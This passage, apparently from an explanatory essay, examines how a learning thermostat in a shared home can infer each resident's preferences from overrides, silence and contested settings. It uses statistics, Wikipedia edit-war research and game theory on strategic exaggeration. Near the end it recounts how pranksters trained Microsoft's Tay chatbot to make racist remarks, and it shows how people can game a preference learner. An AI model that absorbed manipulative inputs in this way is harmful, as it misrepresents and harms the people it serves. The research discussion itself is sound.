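(24 × 20 + 4 × 23) / 28 ≈ 20.4 °C

compared with 20.75 °C after the first two. Ben's share of the overrides has shrunk, so a learner that uses the average still moves towards Ana's ideal. The total number of overrides has also fallen from 16 to 12, which would look like an improvement to anyone who judged the thermostat by how rarely people override it.

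### When silence is informative

Even so, a learner can't easily ignore the periods when nobody overrides. The California households overrode their schedules less than twice a day on average, so almost all of a thermostat log covers time when nobody did anything. Spencer and colleagues also proved that a car can imitate a supervisor's corrections perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. A thermostat that learned only from overrides could similarly fail to learn which temperatures people were happy to leave alone.

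Silence is most useful when overriding is easy and the person has no reason to hold back. In a robot experiment by Korkmaz and Bıyık, people intervened around 30 to 40% of the time, and a model of when they would step in did better than a rule that always predicted they wouldn't. The supervisors whom Teegavarapu and colleagues studied didn't have to worry about annoying a housemate, and they tended to step in when the robot stalled, so their silence was some evidence that it was making progress.

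The nearest equivalent for heating is a person alone in a room with their own thermostat. A private office doesn't guarantee a thermostat. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, having a private office was barely correlated (0.08) with the number of controls a person could use. Someone who puts on a jumper instead of adjusting a thermostat within reach has shown only that the temperature is tolerable in a jumper, although that may be enough for choosing a setting.

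In a shared home, a learner can infer more from silence when it comes from the person who usually gets their way. Suppose the schedule moves to 20 °C and Ana leaves it alone for 12 periods at home. If 20 °C bothered her as much as 21.5 °C did, the chance of her leaving it alone that long would be 1 in 4,096, so the learner can be fairly sure it suits her. But if Ben is silent for the same 12 periods after Ana has reversed everything he tried, he could prefer any temperature. A learner that gives both silences equal weight will conclude that Ben likes Ana's temperature too.

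An auditor could therefore count silence as approval only if the person was at home and awake, had a control they could use, and had recently made a change that nobody reversed. All eight of Ben's periods in the second fortnight would stay blank, and the learner's best evidence about him would still be the four overrides from the first fortnight.

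## Detecting a contest and working out who made each override

An auditor who knows that Ana keeps reversing Ben's changes can take that into account when interpreting his silence. A pooled log doesn't mark reversals, so the auditor must infer them from the times and settings, then work out who made each change. Several patterns suggest a contest, but each can also occur without one.

### Signs of a contest

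| Pattern in the log | If two people are competing | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters of settings | Each person keeps returning to their own ideal | One person likes 20 °C while cooking and 23 °C while resting |
| Quick reversals | Each person undoes the other's change | One person overshoots and corrects, or moves from cooking to resting |
| Settings that vary with who is home | Each person gets their way when the other is out | One person turns up the heating for someone else's sake |

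The two clusters at 20 and 23 °C are the most obvious sign of a contest in Ana and Ben's log, but also the weakest, because one person can want different temperatures for different activities. A study of Ecobee thermostats in California by Méndez and colleagues cites earlier research in which households lowered the setting by about 1 °C for sleep. The 1,263 thermostats in the study's sample had 517 different schedule names, 43 of which described activities such as yoga, showering or watching a film.

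Quick reversals are better evidence, but people who live alone often change their own settings too, as Kane and Sharma found.

If overrides vary with who is home, they at least link a temperature to a person. If 23 °C appears only on days when Ben is in, he is probably part of the reason. But Ana may be the one who turns up the heating, because she knows he feels the cold.

Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes*, reviewed 541 studies and concluded that the same override could reflect a household compromise, care for a vulnerable resident, an unaffordable schedule or a mistake by the automation. Event logs record what changed and when. The team argues that researchers also need data on indoor conditions at the time, knowledge of the household and the residents' own accounts to choose between these explanations.

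Existing software for detecting conflicts in smart homes may not help an auditor with a pooled log. The method in *Impact Conflict Detection of IoT Services in Multi-resident Smart Homes* (2024) uses estimated preferences to assess whether there is a conflict, but the conflict itself may make those preferences hard to estimate from the log.

### A test for quick reversals

If the log has exact times, an auditor can test whether the changes to 23 °C tend to follow changes to 20 °C. Suppose 3 of the 4 changes to 23 °C came within an hour of a change to 20 °C. With 16 waking hours a day, the fortnight has 224 waking hours. The 12 changes to 20 °C each open a one-hour window, and if the windows don't overlap, they cover 12 / 224, or 5.4% of the time. If the two kinds of change were unrelated, each change to 23 °C would have a 5.4% chance of landing in a window, and the chance of at least three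 hits in four would be

4 × 0.054³ × 0.946 + 0.054⁴ ≈ 0.0006

or about 1 in 1,700. The auditor has to choose the length of the window before looking at the log, since trying several and keeping the most striking result would make a coincidence more likely. It is also worth checking the old setting. If a change to 23 °C started from 21.5 °C, the hold at 20 °C had already ended, and there was nothing left to reverse.

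The calculation assumes that people are equally likely to change the thermostat at any waking hour. In fact, they change it when they are at home, and two people who work similar hours are home at similar times. The table shows the same calculation with all 16 overrides falling within a shorter part of the day.

| When people make changes | Hours in the fortnight | Share covered by the windows | Chance of at least 3 hits in 4 |
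|---|---|---|---|
| Any waking hour | 224 | 5.4% | 0.0006 |
| Four hours every evening | 56 | 21% | 0.03 |
| Two hours every evening | 28 | 43% | 0.21 |

If Ana and Ben both get home at six and set the thermostat before eight, three hits in four would happen about a fifth of the time even if neither paid any attention to the other.

A better adjustment preserves people's routines and breaks only the connection between their changes. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics of Disagreement*, did this with about 4.7 million reverts on Wikipedia. A revert restores an earlier version of an article, undoing another editor's work. They counted how often an editor reverted someone who had reverted them in the previous 24 hours. They then shuffled the times of each editor's reverts within a 24-hour window, which kept the general pattern of that person's activity, and counted again.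 In 11 of the 13 language editions (all but Chinese and Japanese), people reverted back more often and faster than in the shuffled data.

The same shuffle would do nothing to a thermostat log in which each person makes one change a day, because there would be no other times that day to swap. An auditor could instead move each change to 23 °C to another evening when both people were in, keeping the time of day the same.

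Suppose Ana and Ben were both at home on eight evenings, and all four changes to 23 °C came at about nine o'clock. On three of the eight evenings, someone had chosen 20 °C between eight and nine. There are 70 ways to spread four changes over eight evenings, and 5 of them include all three evenings with an earlier change to 20 °C. The chance that the changes to 23 °C would fall on all three is therefore 5 / 70, or about 7%, which is weak evidence of a contest. If someone had chosen 20 °C in that hour on seven of the eight evenings, every arrangement would include at least three of those seven, so three matches would be no evidence of a contest.

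Even a very low probability would show only that the two kinds of change go together. One person who cools the kitchen to cook and warms the house to sit down afterwards would produce the same result. The test is therefore most useful when an auditor already has some reason to think two people made the changes.

### How researchers find edit wars

Wikipedia researchers have tested a related measure much more thoroughly. In *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia* (2012), Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues wanted to find edit wars, in which editors fight over an article's content. Their program compares the text of successive versions. If a version is identical to the one before somebody's edit, whoever restored it has reverted that person. The program ignores self-reverts and looks for mutual reverts, where two editors have each reverted the other.

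It then weights each mutual revert by the experience of the less experienced editor:

M = E × sum of min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)

Nᵈ is the number of edits the reverted editor has made to the article, Nʳ is the number the reverting editor has made, and E is the number of editors involved in mutual reverts. Taking the smaller of Nᵈ and Nʳ gives little weight to vandalism, because vandals rarely make many edits before Wikipedia bans them.

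*Edit wars in Wikipedia* (Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues, 2011) compares this measure with simpler ones. For each of five languages, the researchers took the 30 articles each measure ranked as most controversial and judged how many really were.

| Measure | Average share that were controversial |
|---|---|
| Number of edits | 61% |
| Number of reverts | 85% |
| Number of mutual reverts | 92% |
| M | 95% |

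The number of ordinary reverts can be a very misleading sign of controversy for a particular article. The peaceful article on Benjamin Franklin had about 1.4 times as many reverts as the disputed one on Israel and the apartheid analogy. Bursts of editing are also a poor sign, as Yasseri and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between how bursty an article's edits were and how controversial it was. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014) reports that an independent study found M to be among the most reliable measures for very controversial articles.

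For a thermostat, this suggests counting reversals in both directions. Three changes to 23 °C, each shortly after a change to 20 °C, may just mean that Ben warms the room when he gets in. A contest is much more likely if someone then turns the thermostat back to 20 °C each time, as when Ana reversed all four of Ben's changes.

M itself would not work in Ana and Ben's home. It requires knowing who made each edit, which Wikipedia records but a pooled log does not. It also leaves out the highest-scoring pair of editors, to exclude disputes between only two people, so a two-person household would always score zero. The plain count of mutual reverts was nearly as accurate and does not leave out any pair.

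A well-known study of Wikipedia's bots, the programs that make automatic edits, treated reverts between bots as fights. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018), which replicated and extended the study, challenged this interpretation on the grounds that almost a decade of research on how Wikipedia governs its bots had not mentioned conflict on anything like that scale. Thermostats also make automatic changes, for instance when a hold ends or an energy-saving mode starts. An auditor should remove these before counting reversals, or the schedule's changes will look like a person's repeated overrides.

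### Attributing overrides with a mixture model

Suppose the auditor has decided that two people probably share the thermostat. A mixture model treats the log as a blend of two groups of settings, each scattered around a different centre, and estimates which group each override belongs to. The usual way to fit one is to repeat two steps:

1. Start with a guess at the two centres, and calculate the probability that each override belongs to each group.
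2. Move each centre to the average of its group, counting each override in proportion to its probability, and go back to step 1.

With 12 overrides near 20 °C and 4 near 23 °C, the model soon converges on those two centres. It can't link either group to a person, so someone who knows the household has to identify the cooler group as Ana's.

The difficult cases are in between. Suppose a new change to 22 °C appears in the log. Going by the existing counts, the odds are 3 to 1 that any given override is Ana's. If each person's settings have a standard deviation of 1 °C around their ideal, the odds that this one is Ben's are

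(1 / 3) × exp(−(22 − 23)² / 2) / exp(−(22 − 20)² / 2) ≈ 1.5

which is a probability of about 0.60. The table gives the result for other settings, and shows how much it depends on the starting odds.

| New setting | Probability that it is Ben's, starting at 3 to 1 for Ana | Starting at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0.4% | 1% |
| 21 °C | 7% | 18% |
| 22 °C | 60% | 82% |
| 23 °C | 97% | 99% |

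Because the starting odds come from how many overrides each person has made, the person who has made more gets more of the credit for doubtful ones.

A more serious problem is that Ana may have made the change to 22 °C as a concession. If Ben has set 23 °C and she finds it too hot, she might turn it down only to the bottom of his comfort band. The model cannot represent this because it assumes that people always aim for their own ideal. It would probably attribute the change to Ben and slightly lower its estimate of his ideal, and further compromises by Ana would lower that estimate more.

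The old setting can help identify who made an override. Somebody who turns the thermostat down from 23 to 22 °C wants the room cooler, and Ben, whose ideal is 23 °C, has no obvious reason to do that. A model that uses only the new setting loses this information.

### How well this works on shared film accounts

Film services have a similar problem when several people rate films from one account. Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2014), in *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, tried to tell these people apart by their ratings alone. Their most relevant method starts by assigning each film at random to one of two viewers. It then alternates between estimating each viewer's taste and reassigning each film to the viewer whose taste better predicts its rating.

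One study merged the two people's ratings in each of 272 real two-person households where it was known who had rated what. Its method for separating the two people did better than chance in 41% of these households. It did so in 88% of 300 artificial households, each made by pairing two Netflix users at random. The Netflix users had each rated at least 500 films, so the amount of data may explain part of the gap. Taste may explain some of it too, because the method did worst when the two people had similar tastes, which is probably more common among people who live together.

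That kind of failure often matters less. A mixture model would struggle to separate two people whose ideals were 20.5 and 21.5 °C, but their comfort bands would overlap and 21 °C would suit both.

Zhang and colleagues also found that they could attribute some films with high confidence even when the overall split was no better than guessing. These were films that one viewer's estimated taste predicted well and the other's badly. An auditor could likewise attribute settings near 20 and 23 °C and leave those in between unattributed.

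It was harder to tell whether an account had two users at all. In a test where a third of the accounts were shared, the researchers identified about 70% of the shared ones, but 40% of the accounts they selected belonged to one person. Among 54,390 real Netflix accounts, where the true number of shared accounts is unknown, one version of the detection method classified 17,558 as shared and a stricter version only 4,072.

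Newer methods try to estimate the number of users as well. *DisenReason* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates an account's history into faster and slower rhythms and combines them into a summary of the whole account. It then extracts one presumed user at a time from the summary, stopping when the latest closely resembles the one before. On four data sets, two of them synthetic, it improved on the best existing methods by 1.6% to 12.6%, depending on the data and the measure.

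Those scores measure how well the method predicts the next item, not how accurately it counts users. Cheng and colleagues report how many users the method inferred for individual accounts, but not how many there actually were. The method could treat one person's two moods as two users and still make good recommendations. A thermostat that made the same mistake would treat one person who wants different temperatures for cooking and resting as two people who disagree.

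### Other evidence of who made a change

When the temperature doesn't make clear who made an override, other evidence can. Suppose the change to 22 °C came through Ben's app account, and Ben is nine times as likely as Ana to use it. The odds that Ben made the change rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 13 to 1, a probability of 93%.

An account is good evidence of who made an override only if one person uses it. *I Might be Using His... But It is Also Mine!* (2026) found that about 95% of participants shared their account with someone. The services it studied, mostly for streaming, at least offer several profiles per account, whereas Korus-Du and colleagues warn that heating systems may treat a single account holder as the whole household.

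Some changes don't involve an account. Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, built an app that gave each member of a household a separate account. The first user logged in with a password, and the app recognised the others by their phones. Voice assistant commands bypassed these accounts, and one participant used this to let her mother-in-law control the house without installing anything. The app also labelled some changes "Triggered by an automation or manually", because the system behind it did not distinguish the two.

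Phones can also show who was at home. If only Ben's phone was in the house when someone turned a dial on the wall, Ben probably did it. Phone location doesn't help when both phones are there, which is when most reversals happen, and reversals are the overrides an auditor most needs to attribute.

Méndez and colleagues found 517 schedule names, 13 of which identified a person. But the three factory names, Home, Sleep and Away, covered 94.3% of the hourly records, so most logs will not contain a person's name. When a schedule is named after someone, the name shows whom the schedule is for, but someone else may have overridden it.

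### The privacy cost of adding names

A log with names records when each person was at home, when they were awake and how they adjusted the heating. People may share an account partly to avoid this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sharing can be an unconscious way to protect privacy, and note that companies could use the results of separating users to target advertising. An auditor who separates Ana from Ben removes that protection from both of them, and perhaps from guests who never consented.

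Zeng and Roesner's study is the best evidence here on how people react when a system names them. Seven households in the Seattle area, with 19 active participants, used the app for about a month. Whenever a device changed state, the app could send everyone a notification of what had changed and who or what had caused it. No participant said that this had affected their sense of privacy or reported learning anything new about the others. Fourteen participants left the notifications on for every device throughout.

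Zeng and Roesner deliberately studied cooperative households and recruited volunteers who were interested in smart homes. Most participants trusted each other too much to bother restricting who could use what, and people in small flats could hear or see most of what the notifications reported anyway. Most of the devices were lights and sensors, and only one household had a connected thermostat. But they also cite earlier research in which people felt they had lost privacy because others could follow their behaviour through a smart home's logs. Even in their own study, one roommate used the notifications to check whether anyone was going into the bedroom.

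Ana and Ben have more reason to care. If Ana got a notification every time Ben chose 23 °C, she could reverse it sooner, and he might stop trying. Naming users would then change the behaviour the auditor wanted to measure. The polls in British Columbia suggest that some people wait for a partner to leave before they adjust the thermostat, and for them anonymity may be the only way to get the temperature they want.

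An auditor can reduce the harm by withholding names from other members of the household and storing only labels such as A and B, which are enough for counting reversals. But in a two-person home, either person could guess which label is whose. Asking people to identify themselves would at least give them the chance to refuse.

Stored logs can also leak. During Zeng and Roesner's study, a misconfigured firewall and database may have exposed participants' log data, hashed passwords, and temporary access tokens. The researchers fixed the problem within 24 hours of discovering it and offered all participants the chance to withdraw, but none did.

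## Modelling an override as a move against another person

Even when a learner knows who made each override, the temperature that person chose may not be the one they want. If Ana and Ben realise that the thermostat learns from both of them, each has a reason to choose a more extreme setting than they want, to move the learned temperature closer to their own preference. A learner can allow for this by treating each override as a move in a game between them. It then has to assume how strategically people behave, and a wrong assumption can make its estimates as inaccurate as if it had treated every setting as the person's true preference.

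### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

In *Strategy-proof Thermal Comfort Voting in Buildings* (2014), Zhang, Lam and Wang describe three people who share an air conditioner and want 23, 25 and 26 °C. If the system averages their requests, honest requests give 24.7 °C. The person who wants 23 °C can lower the average to 24 °C by asking for 21 °C.

For Ana and Ben, suppose the learner takes one typical setting from each of them and averages the two. Equal weights remove the advantage of overriding more often, so only the temperatures matter. Suppose also that the thermostat accepts settings from 16 to 28 °C, and that Ana and Ben care only about the learned average, perhaps because holds are very short. Honest settings of 20 and 23 °C would give 21.5 °C, but neither person has a reason to stay there:

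1. Ana wants an average of 20 °C, so she chooses 17 °C.
2. Ben would need 29 °C to bring the average back to 23 °C. He chooses the maximum, 28 °C, and the average becomes 22.5 °C.
3. Ana would now need 12 °C. She chooses the minimum, 16 °C, and the average becomes 22 °C.

Ana would still like to go lower and Ben higher, but the thermostat doesn't allow it. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. A learner that treats the settings as ideal temperatures infers ideals of 16 and 28 °C, which are wrong by four and five degrees. The 22 °C it learns is only just warm enough for Ben and too warm for Ana.

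That 22 °C is the midpoint of the thermostat's range. *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) showed that a median formula gives the outcome when people vote strategically on an average. For two people with equal weight, the outcome is the median of their two ideals and the midpoint of the range, which here are 20, 23 and 22. The outcome can therefore depend on the range the manufacturer chose. If the range were 10 to 30 °C, the midpoint would be 20 °C and Ana would get exactly what she wants.

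If people are weighted by their number of overrides, Ana's 12 to Ben's 4 make her setting count for three quarters of the average. Ben still chooses 28 °C, but Ana no longer has to go to the limit. She can bring the average to her ideal of 20 °C by choosing 17.3 °C. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, describe the same pattern for equally weighted votes. When people with different ideals vote on a single quantity, at most one person votes inside the limits, and that person gets exactly their ideal.

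A learner with a different rule would reward a different tactic. The grouping rule in the Nest patent keeps the last temperature in a run of changes, so it rewards whoever turns the dial last. Google's Auto-Schedule looks for repeated similar changes, so it rewards persistence. The remaining calculations assume averaging because it is simple and the standard methods described earlier amount to it.

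### When people live with what they choose

An override usually changes the room as well as the learner's data, so a person who exaggerates has to sit in the result. Suppose each person chooses a setting that minimises

b × (own setting − ideal)² + (average − ideal)²

The first term is the person's discomfort during their own hold, and the second is their discomfort at the learned temperature afterwards. The weight b is how much the hold matters compared with what comes later. Longer holds raise b, and a learned schedule that stays in place for months lowers it. Ana also has to live with Ben's settings, but in this model her choice doesn't change them, so they don't affect which setting is best for her.

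Raising one person's setting by a degree raises the average by half a degree. At the best setting a small change makes no difference to the total, which means that

2b × (own setting − ideal) + (average − ideal) = 0

There is one such equation for Ana and one for Ben. Adding them gives

(2b + 1) × (2 × average − 43) = 0

so the average is 21.5 °C whatever b is. Putting that back into each equation gives

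Ana's setting = 20 − 0.75 / b

Ben's setting = 23 + 0.75 / b

as long as both settings are within the thermostat's range.

| b | Ana's setting | Ben's setting | Learned average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.9 °C | 23.1 °C | 21.5 °C |
| 1 | 19.25 °C | 23.75 °C | 21.5 °C |
| 0.25 | 17 °C | 26 °C | 21.5 °C |
| 0.1 or less | 16 °C | 28 °C | 22 °C |

Until they reach the limits, the two exaggerations cancel out. Ana and Ben get the same learned temperature as if both had been honest, but are less comfortable during their own holds. At b = 0.25, each person's total cost is 4.5, compared with 2.25 if both were honest. Yet either of them would be worse off being honest alone. If Ben chose an honest 23 °C, Ana's best setting would be 18.5 °C, which would bring the average to 20.75 °C. Her cost would fall to about 1.1 and his would rise to about 5.1.

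The exaggerations no longer cancel if one person minds the hold less. Suppose Ana usually changes the thermostat on her way out, so her b is 0.25, while Ben stays in the room and his b is 1. The equations then give settings of 18 and 24 °C and an average of 21 °C, the top of Ana's comfort band. She gets more of what she wants because exaggerating bothers her less, although she may care no more about the temperature than he does.

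### Working back to the ideals

A learner that knows b can undo the exaggeration. Rearranging the condition for the best setting gives

ideal = (2b × setting + average) / (2b + 1)

With b = 0.25, Ana's 17 °C and the average of 21.5 °C give an inferred preference of (8.5 + 21.5) / 1.5, or 20 °C, and Ben's 26 °C gives 23 °C. This kind of calculation, called inverse game theory, assumes that people's choices are in equilibrium and infers what they want from those choices.

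The table shows what the learner infers when it has the wrong value of b. Each cell gives Ana's inferred ideal, then Ben's. Their true ideals are always 20 and 23 °C.

| How Ana and Ben behave | Learner assumes honesty | Learner assumes b = 1 | Learner assumes b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly | 20 and 23 °C | 20.5 and 22.5 °C | 21 and 22 °C |
| Strategically, b = 1 | 19.25 and 23.75 °C | 20 and 23 °C | 20.75 and 22.25 °C |
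| Strategically, b = 0.25 | 17 and 26 °C | 18.5 and 24.5 °C | 20 and 23 °C |

A learner that assumes too little exaggeration will overestimate the disagreement. Underestimating it by assuming too much may be the worse mistake. If Ana and Ben are honest and the learner assumes b = 0.25, it infers ideal temperatures only a degree apart, with comfort bands that overlap between 21 and 22 °C. It would conclude that 21.5 °C suits them both, although neither of them is comfortable at that temperature.

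The correction is also unfair to an honest person who lives with a strategic one. In the case where Ana chose 18.5 °C and Ben honestly chose 23 °C, a learner that assumes b = 0.25 for both estimates her ideal correctly but puts his at 21.5 °C. Ben would lose twice, because Ana's exaggeration has already pulled the average down and the learner then treats his true preference as an exaggeration too.

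The formula also fails once someone reaches a limit. If Ana chooses 16 °C because she can't go lower, she would have made the same choice with any lower ideal, so her setting gives only an upper bound on her ideal. When only the average matters (b = 0) and the settings are at the limits of 16 and 28 °C, the learner can infer only that Ana's ideal is at most 22 °C and Ben's is at least 22 °C.

The settings alone don't reveal b. Settings of 17 and 26 °C fit two honest people with those ideals just as well as two exaggerating people with ideals of 20 and 23 °C, and both explanations predict the same settings tomorrow. To tell them apart, the learner needs periods when people have less reason to exaggerate. If Ben goes away for a few weeks and the learner uses only Ana's settings, she has nobody to pull against and should choose 20 °C. If she chose 17 °C while he was home, the condition above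 gives

b = (21.5 − 20) / (2 × (20 − 17)) = 0.25

This assumes that her ideal stayed the same and that she wasn't trying to influence the schedule for his return. Switching the learning off for a while would serve the same purpose if both of them knew it was off, but it wouldn't stop them from reacting to each other's settings in the room.

### Robots that assist several people

AI researchers study a general form of this problem called an assistance game, where a person and a machine act together to achieve what the person wants, which the machine doesn't know at first. The person has an incentive to teach the machine honestly because they share a goal. Most of this work involves only one person. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines the game with one human and one assistant, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences change over time but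 doesn't add a second human.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people who want different things. In the version it analyses most closely, each person demonstrates a behaviour, and the robot then tries to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. Each person cares only about their own reward, so they may do better by demonstrating something they don't want.

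The difficulty extends beyond any one learning method. Fickinger and colleagues applied the philosopher Allan Gibbard's theorem about rules for collective choice, including rules that involve chance. They call a rule straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. The theorem implies that a rule can be straightforward only if it limits the outcome to two options, lets one person choose, or picks at random between rules of those kinds. A thermostat with only two temperatures would be an example of the first kind, and one that responds to a single member of the household would be an example of the second.

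Gibbard's theorem allows for any preferences, which makes it less of a problem for thermostats than for robots. Most people have a single favourite temperature and like others less the further they are from it. With such preferences, some rules, such as taking the median request, remove the incentive to exaggerate. Fickinger and colleagues argue that demonstrations of real tasks usually reflect more complicated preferences.

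They also considered whether manipulation might be possible in principle but too hard to work out. It isn't for feature matching, a common family of learning methods. A feature is something measurable about a behaviour, such as how long a robot spends in each part of a room. The learner looks for a reward function whose best behaviour has the same features as the average demonstration. A strategic person can therefore take the features they want the robot to have, multiply by the number of people, subtract everyone else's features, and give whatever possible demonstration comes closest. For Ana this is

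2 × 20 − 23 = 17

which is the setting she chose in the first step of the contest over the average. In general, Fickinger and colleagues showed that the calculation is a least-squares problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed doesn't explode as the problem grows. The person does have to know what the others demonstrated. A housemate can get that from the thermostat's display.

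An earlier version of the paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), describes a test in a small simulated grid with three features. One simulated person valued two of the features. That person's best demonstration was honest when the other person valued one of the same features, but not when the other person cared only about the third. So the incentive to mislead depends on the other person's preferences as well as on the learning method.

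### When honesty returns

The results are more encouraging when demonstrations have consequences of their own. Fickinger and colleagues add the reward a person gets directly from their demonstration, multiplied by a weight that plays the same role as b in the thermostat model. They proved that if rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, every rule is straightforward once the weight exceeds M. If rewards can take other values, the weight has to exceed M / γ, where γ is the smallest gap between a person's best reward and any lower one. Roughly, a false demonstration then loses the person more reward than they could gain from the robot.

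A thermostat with finely spaced settings has a very small γ, because Ana loses almost nothing by choosing 19.9 instead of 20 °C. This is why her setting in the formula gets closer to 20 °C as b increases but never reaches it. If the thermostat instead moves in half-degree steps, Ana loses 0.25b during the hold by going down to 19.5 °C. She gains at most 1.94 from the lower average, when Ben has chosen 28 °C. Once b exceeds 7.75, her best setting is therefore 20 °C whatever Ben does.

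A smaller weight can still reduce manipulation. Fickinger and colleagues looked at three people voting among three options, where the option with the most votes wins and ties are broken at random. Each person's utilities for the options add up to 1. When the vote has no direct consequences, a third of a person's possible utility functions are manipulable, meaning the person's best vote depends on how the others vote. When the person also gets the option they vote for, with a weight of 1, the share falls to a ninth.

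For example, suppose someone's utilities for three options are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and one of the other two voters has voted for the person's second choice and the other for their third. An honest vote makes a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average. A vote for the second choice makes it win, which is worth 0.4, so the dishonest vote is better. If the person also gets whatever they vote for, an honest vote is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and a dishonest one is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the honest vote is better.

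Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released on Twitter in 2016 that learned from its conversations. In less than 24 hours, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks by sending it a large number of extreme messages. The researchers argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages would have had consequences for the senders. That seems plausible, although nobody tested it. Their results also deal mainly with how extreme the inputs are, rather than how many there are. A person loses almost nothing by repeating an override at their true ideal, so longer holds might lead Ana to set the temperature she really wants without stopping her from overriding more often than Ben.

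Honest demonstrations can also leave out information a robot needs. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of two people choosing among three options, where one person's utilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and the other's are 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would demonstrate it. A learner that recovered Ana's and Ben's ideals perfectly would still lack information about how much each of them minded a compromise.

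### An office that voted on its lighting

*Social Game for Building Energy Efficiency* (Konstantakopoulos, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known attempt to infer preferences from a real contest over a shared setting. Twenty people in an office at the University of California, Berkeley, voted on how bright the lights should be, from 0 to 100% of the maximum, and the system set the lights to the average vote. People could see each other's points and energy use, and could change their own votes at any time.

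The researchers wanted to save energy, so they turned voting on the light level into a game. The lights had previously been at 90%. People earned points for voting below that level, and more points the lower they voted compared with their colleagues. The points improved their chances in a lottery for three Amazon gift cards.

The researchers assumed that each person was trying to maximise

−(average − own vote)² + θ × ln(own points)

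where the first term represents comfort, the second represents the wish to win, and θ is how much the person cares about winning compared with comfort. They treated each set of votes as roughly a Nash equilibrium. If it were exactly one, a small change in anyone's vote would make no difference to that person's total, so the slope would be zero. They therefore chose the value of θ for each person that brought the slopes as close to zero as possible. This is the same step as working back to Ana's ideal, except that they were looking for a weight instead of an ideal.

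They then used the fitted model to predict votes one day ahead, and compared it with simpler methods.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium of the estimated game | 12.46 |
| Repeating the person's last vote | 13.42 |
| A standard time-series model (ARIMA) | 13.92 |
| Assuming the default lighting level | 16.96 |

The game model was the most accurate, but its error was only about 7% lower than that of repeating the last vote. This modestly supports treating the votes as moves in a game, but it isn't evidence that the model correctly estimated how bright people wanted the lights to be.

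The comfort term can't reveal that, because it treats each person's vote as their ideal, and the model has no separate number for what a person likes. It therefore can't represent someone who exaggerates about comfort. If Ana voted for 16 °C in order to get 20 °C, the term would score an average of 16 °C as perfect for her and 20 °C as a bad miss. Without the lottery, any level would also be an equilibrium as long as everyone voted for it, because the term is at its best when a person votes for the average, whatever that is.

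The points make the votes even harder to interpret. One occupant often voted for 0%, which appears in the model as a strong wish to win. The person might also have liked working by daylight, or wanted to lower an average that colleagues kept too high. When the researchers returned the default to 90% for the last part of the study, the office still used about 3 kWh a day less than before the game. So people were voting for dimmer lights, but we can't tell how many preferred them and how many were trying to win a gift card.

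*A Robust Utility Learning Framework via Inverse Optimization* (Konstantakopoulos, Ratliff and colleagues, 2017) later extended the experiment to 285 days and 6,885 votes. It used the longer record to improve the estimates, mainly by allowing for correlated errors between people and combining estimates from many resampled versions of the data. The paper reports detailed results for a 42-day period in which the default was 20%, with a fifth of the data kept back for testing. On individual votes, the typical error (the root mean squared error) fell from 22.5 with the basic method to 8.3 with the best resampling method, and to 6.4 when the method also used correlations between people's votes to adjust the estimates.

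The basic method also badly misjudged at least one occupant, who nearly always voted for zero. Its estimates suggested that this person cared more about the lighting than about winning, whereas the improved estimates suggested the opposite. The researchers warned that incentives based on the earlier estimate could work poorly and leave people dissatisfied. The improved estimates still depend on an assumed model of this trade-off, so they could be wrong in the same way if the model leaves out an important motive.

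The 2017 paper acknowledges that a person's vote may exaggerate their ideal level, because an extreme vote can push the average towards what they want. Konstantakopoulos and colleagues then "set this type of gaming aside" and kept the same comfort term. That was reasonable for a project about designing incentives to save energy, but it means the largest data set of this kind cannot show whether people exaggerated.

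### Whether people really exaggerate

One objection to this model is that hardly anyone thinks about a thermostat this way. Ana would have to know that it averages her settings with Ben's, guess what he will choose, and decide that a cold evening now is worth a cooler schedule later. Most people don't know how their thermostat learns, and some misunderstand how the heating itself works.

However, laboratory evidence suggests that people can arrive at exaggeration by trial and error. De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, gave 168 students positions on a line from 0 to 20. In each round, groups of 21 voted for numbers on the line, the average became the result, and people earned more the closer it was to their own position. Among people who knew how the positions were spread out, 44.4% of votes were at the extreme that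 theory recommends and only 8.9% were exactly honest. (These figures leave out people at 0, 10 and 20, whose honest and strategic votes would have been the same.)

Experience made extreme votes more common. In one phase, people kept the same position for five rounds and saw the result after each. Among those who hadn't been told the others' positions, the share of extreme votes rose from about 30% in the first two rounds to 51% in the last two. There was no such rise in the phase without feedback. Some of the increase disappeared when people moved to a new position, so they may have learned what worked in one position without fully understanding why. Someone with a thermostat could learn the same way, since they have a fairly stable ideal temperature and may have years to experiment.

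Home conditions are less favourable in other respects. The students saw a result immediately and earned money for it, while a learned schedule may take a week to change, and the weather or a housemate may change the room's temperature in the meantime. The students also didn't have to sit in a cold room after voting for zero, so the experiment corresponds to b = 0. Of the students, 38% had taken a course in game theory, and they were more likely to vote strategically.

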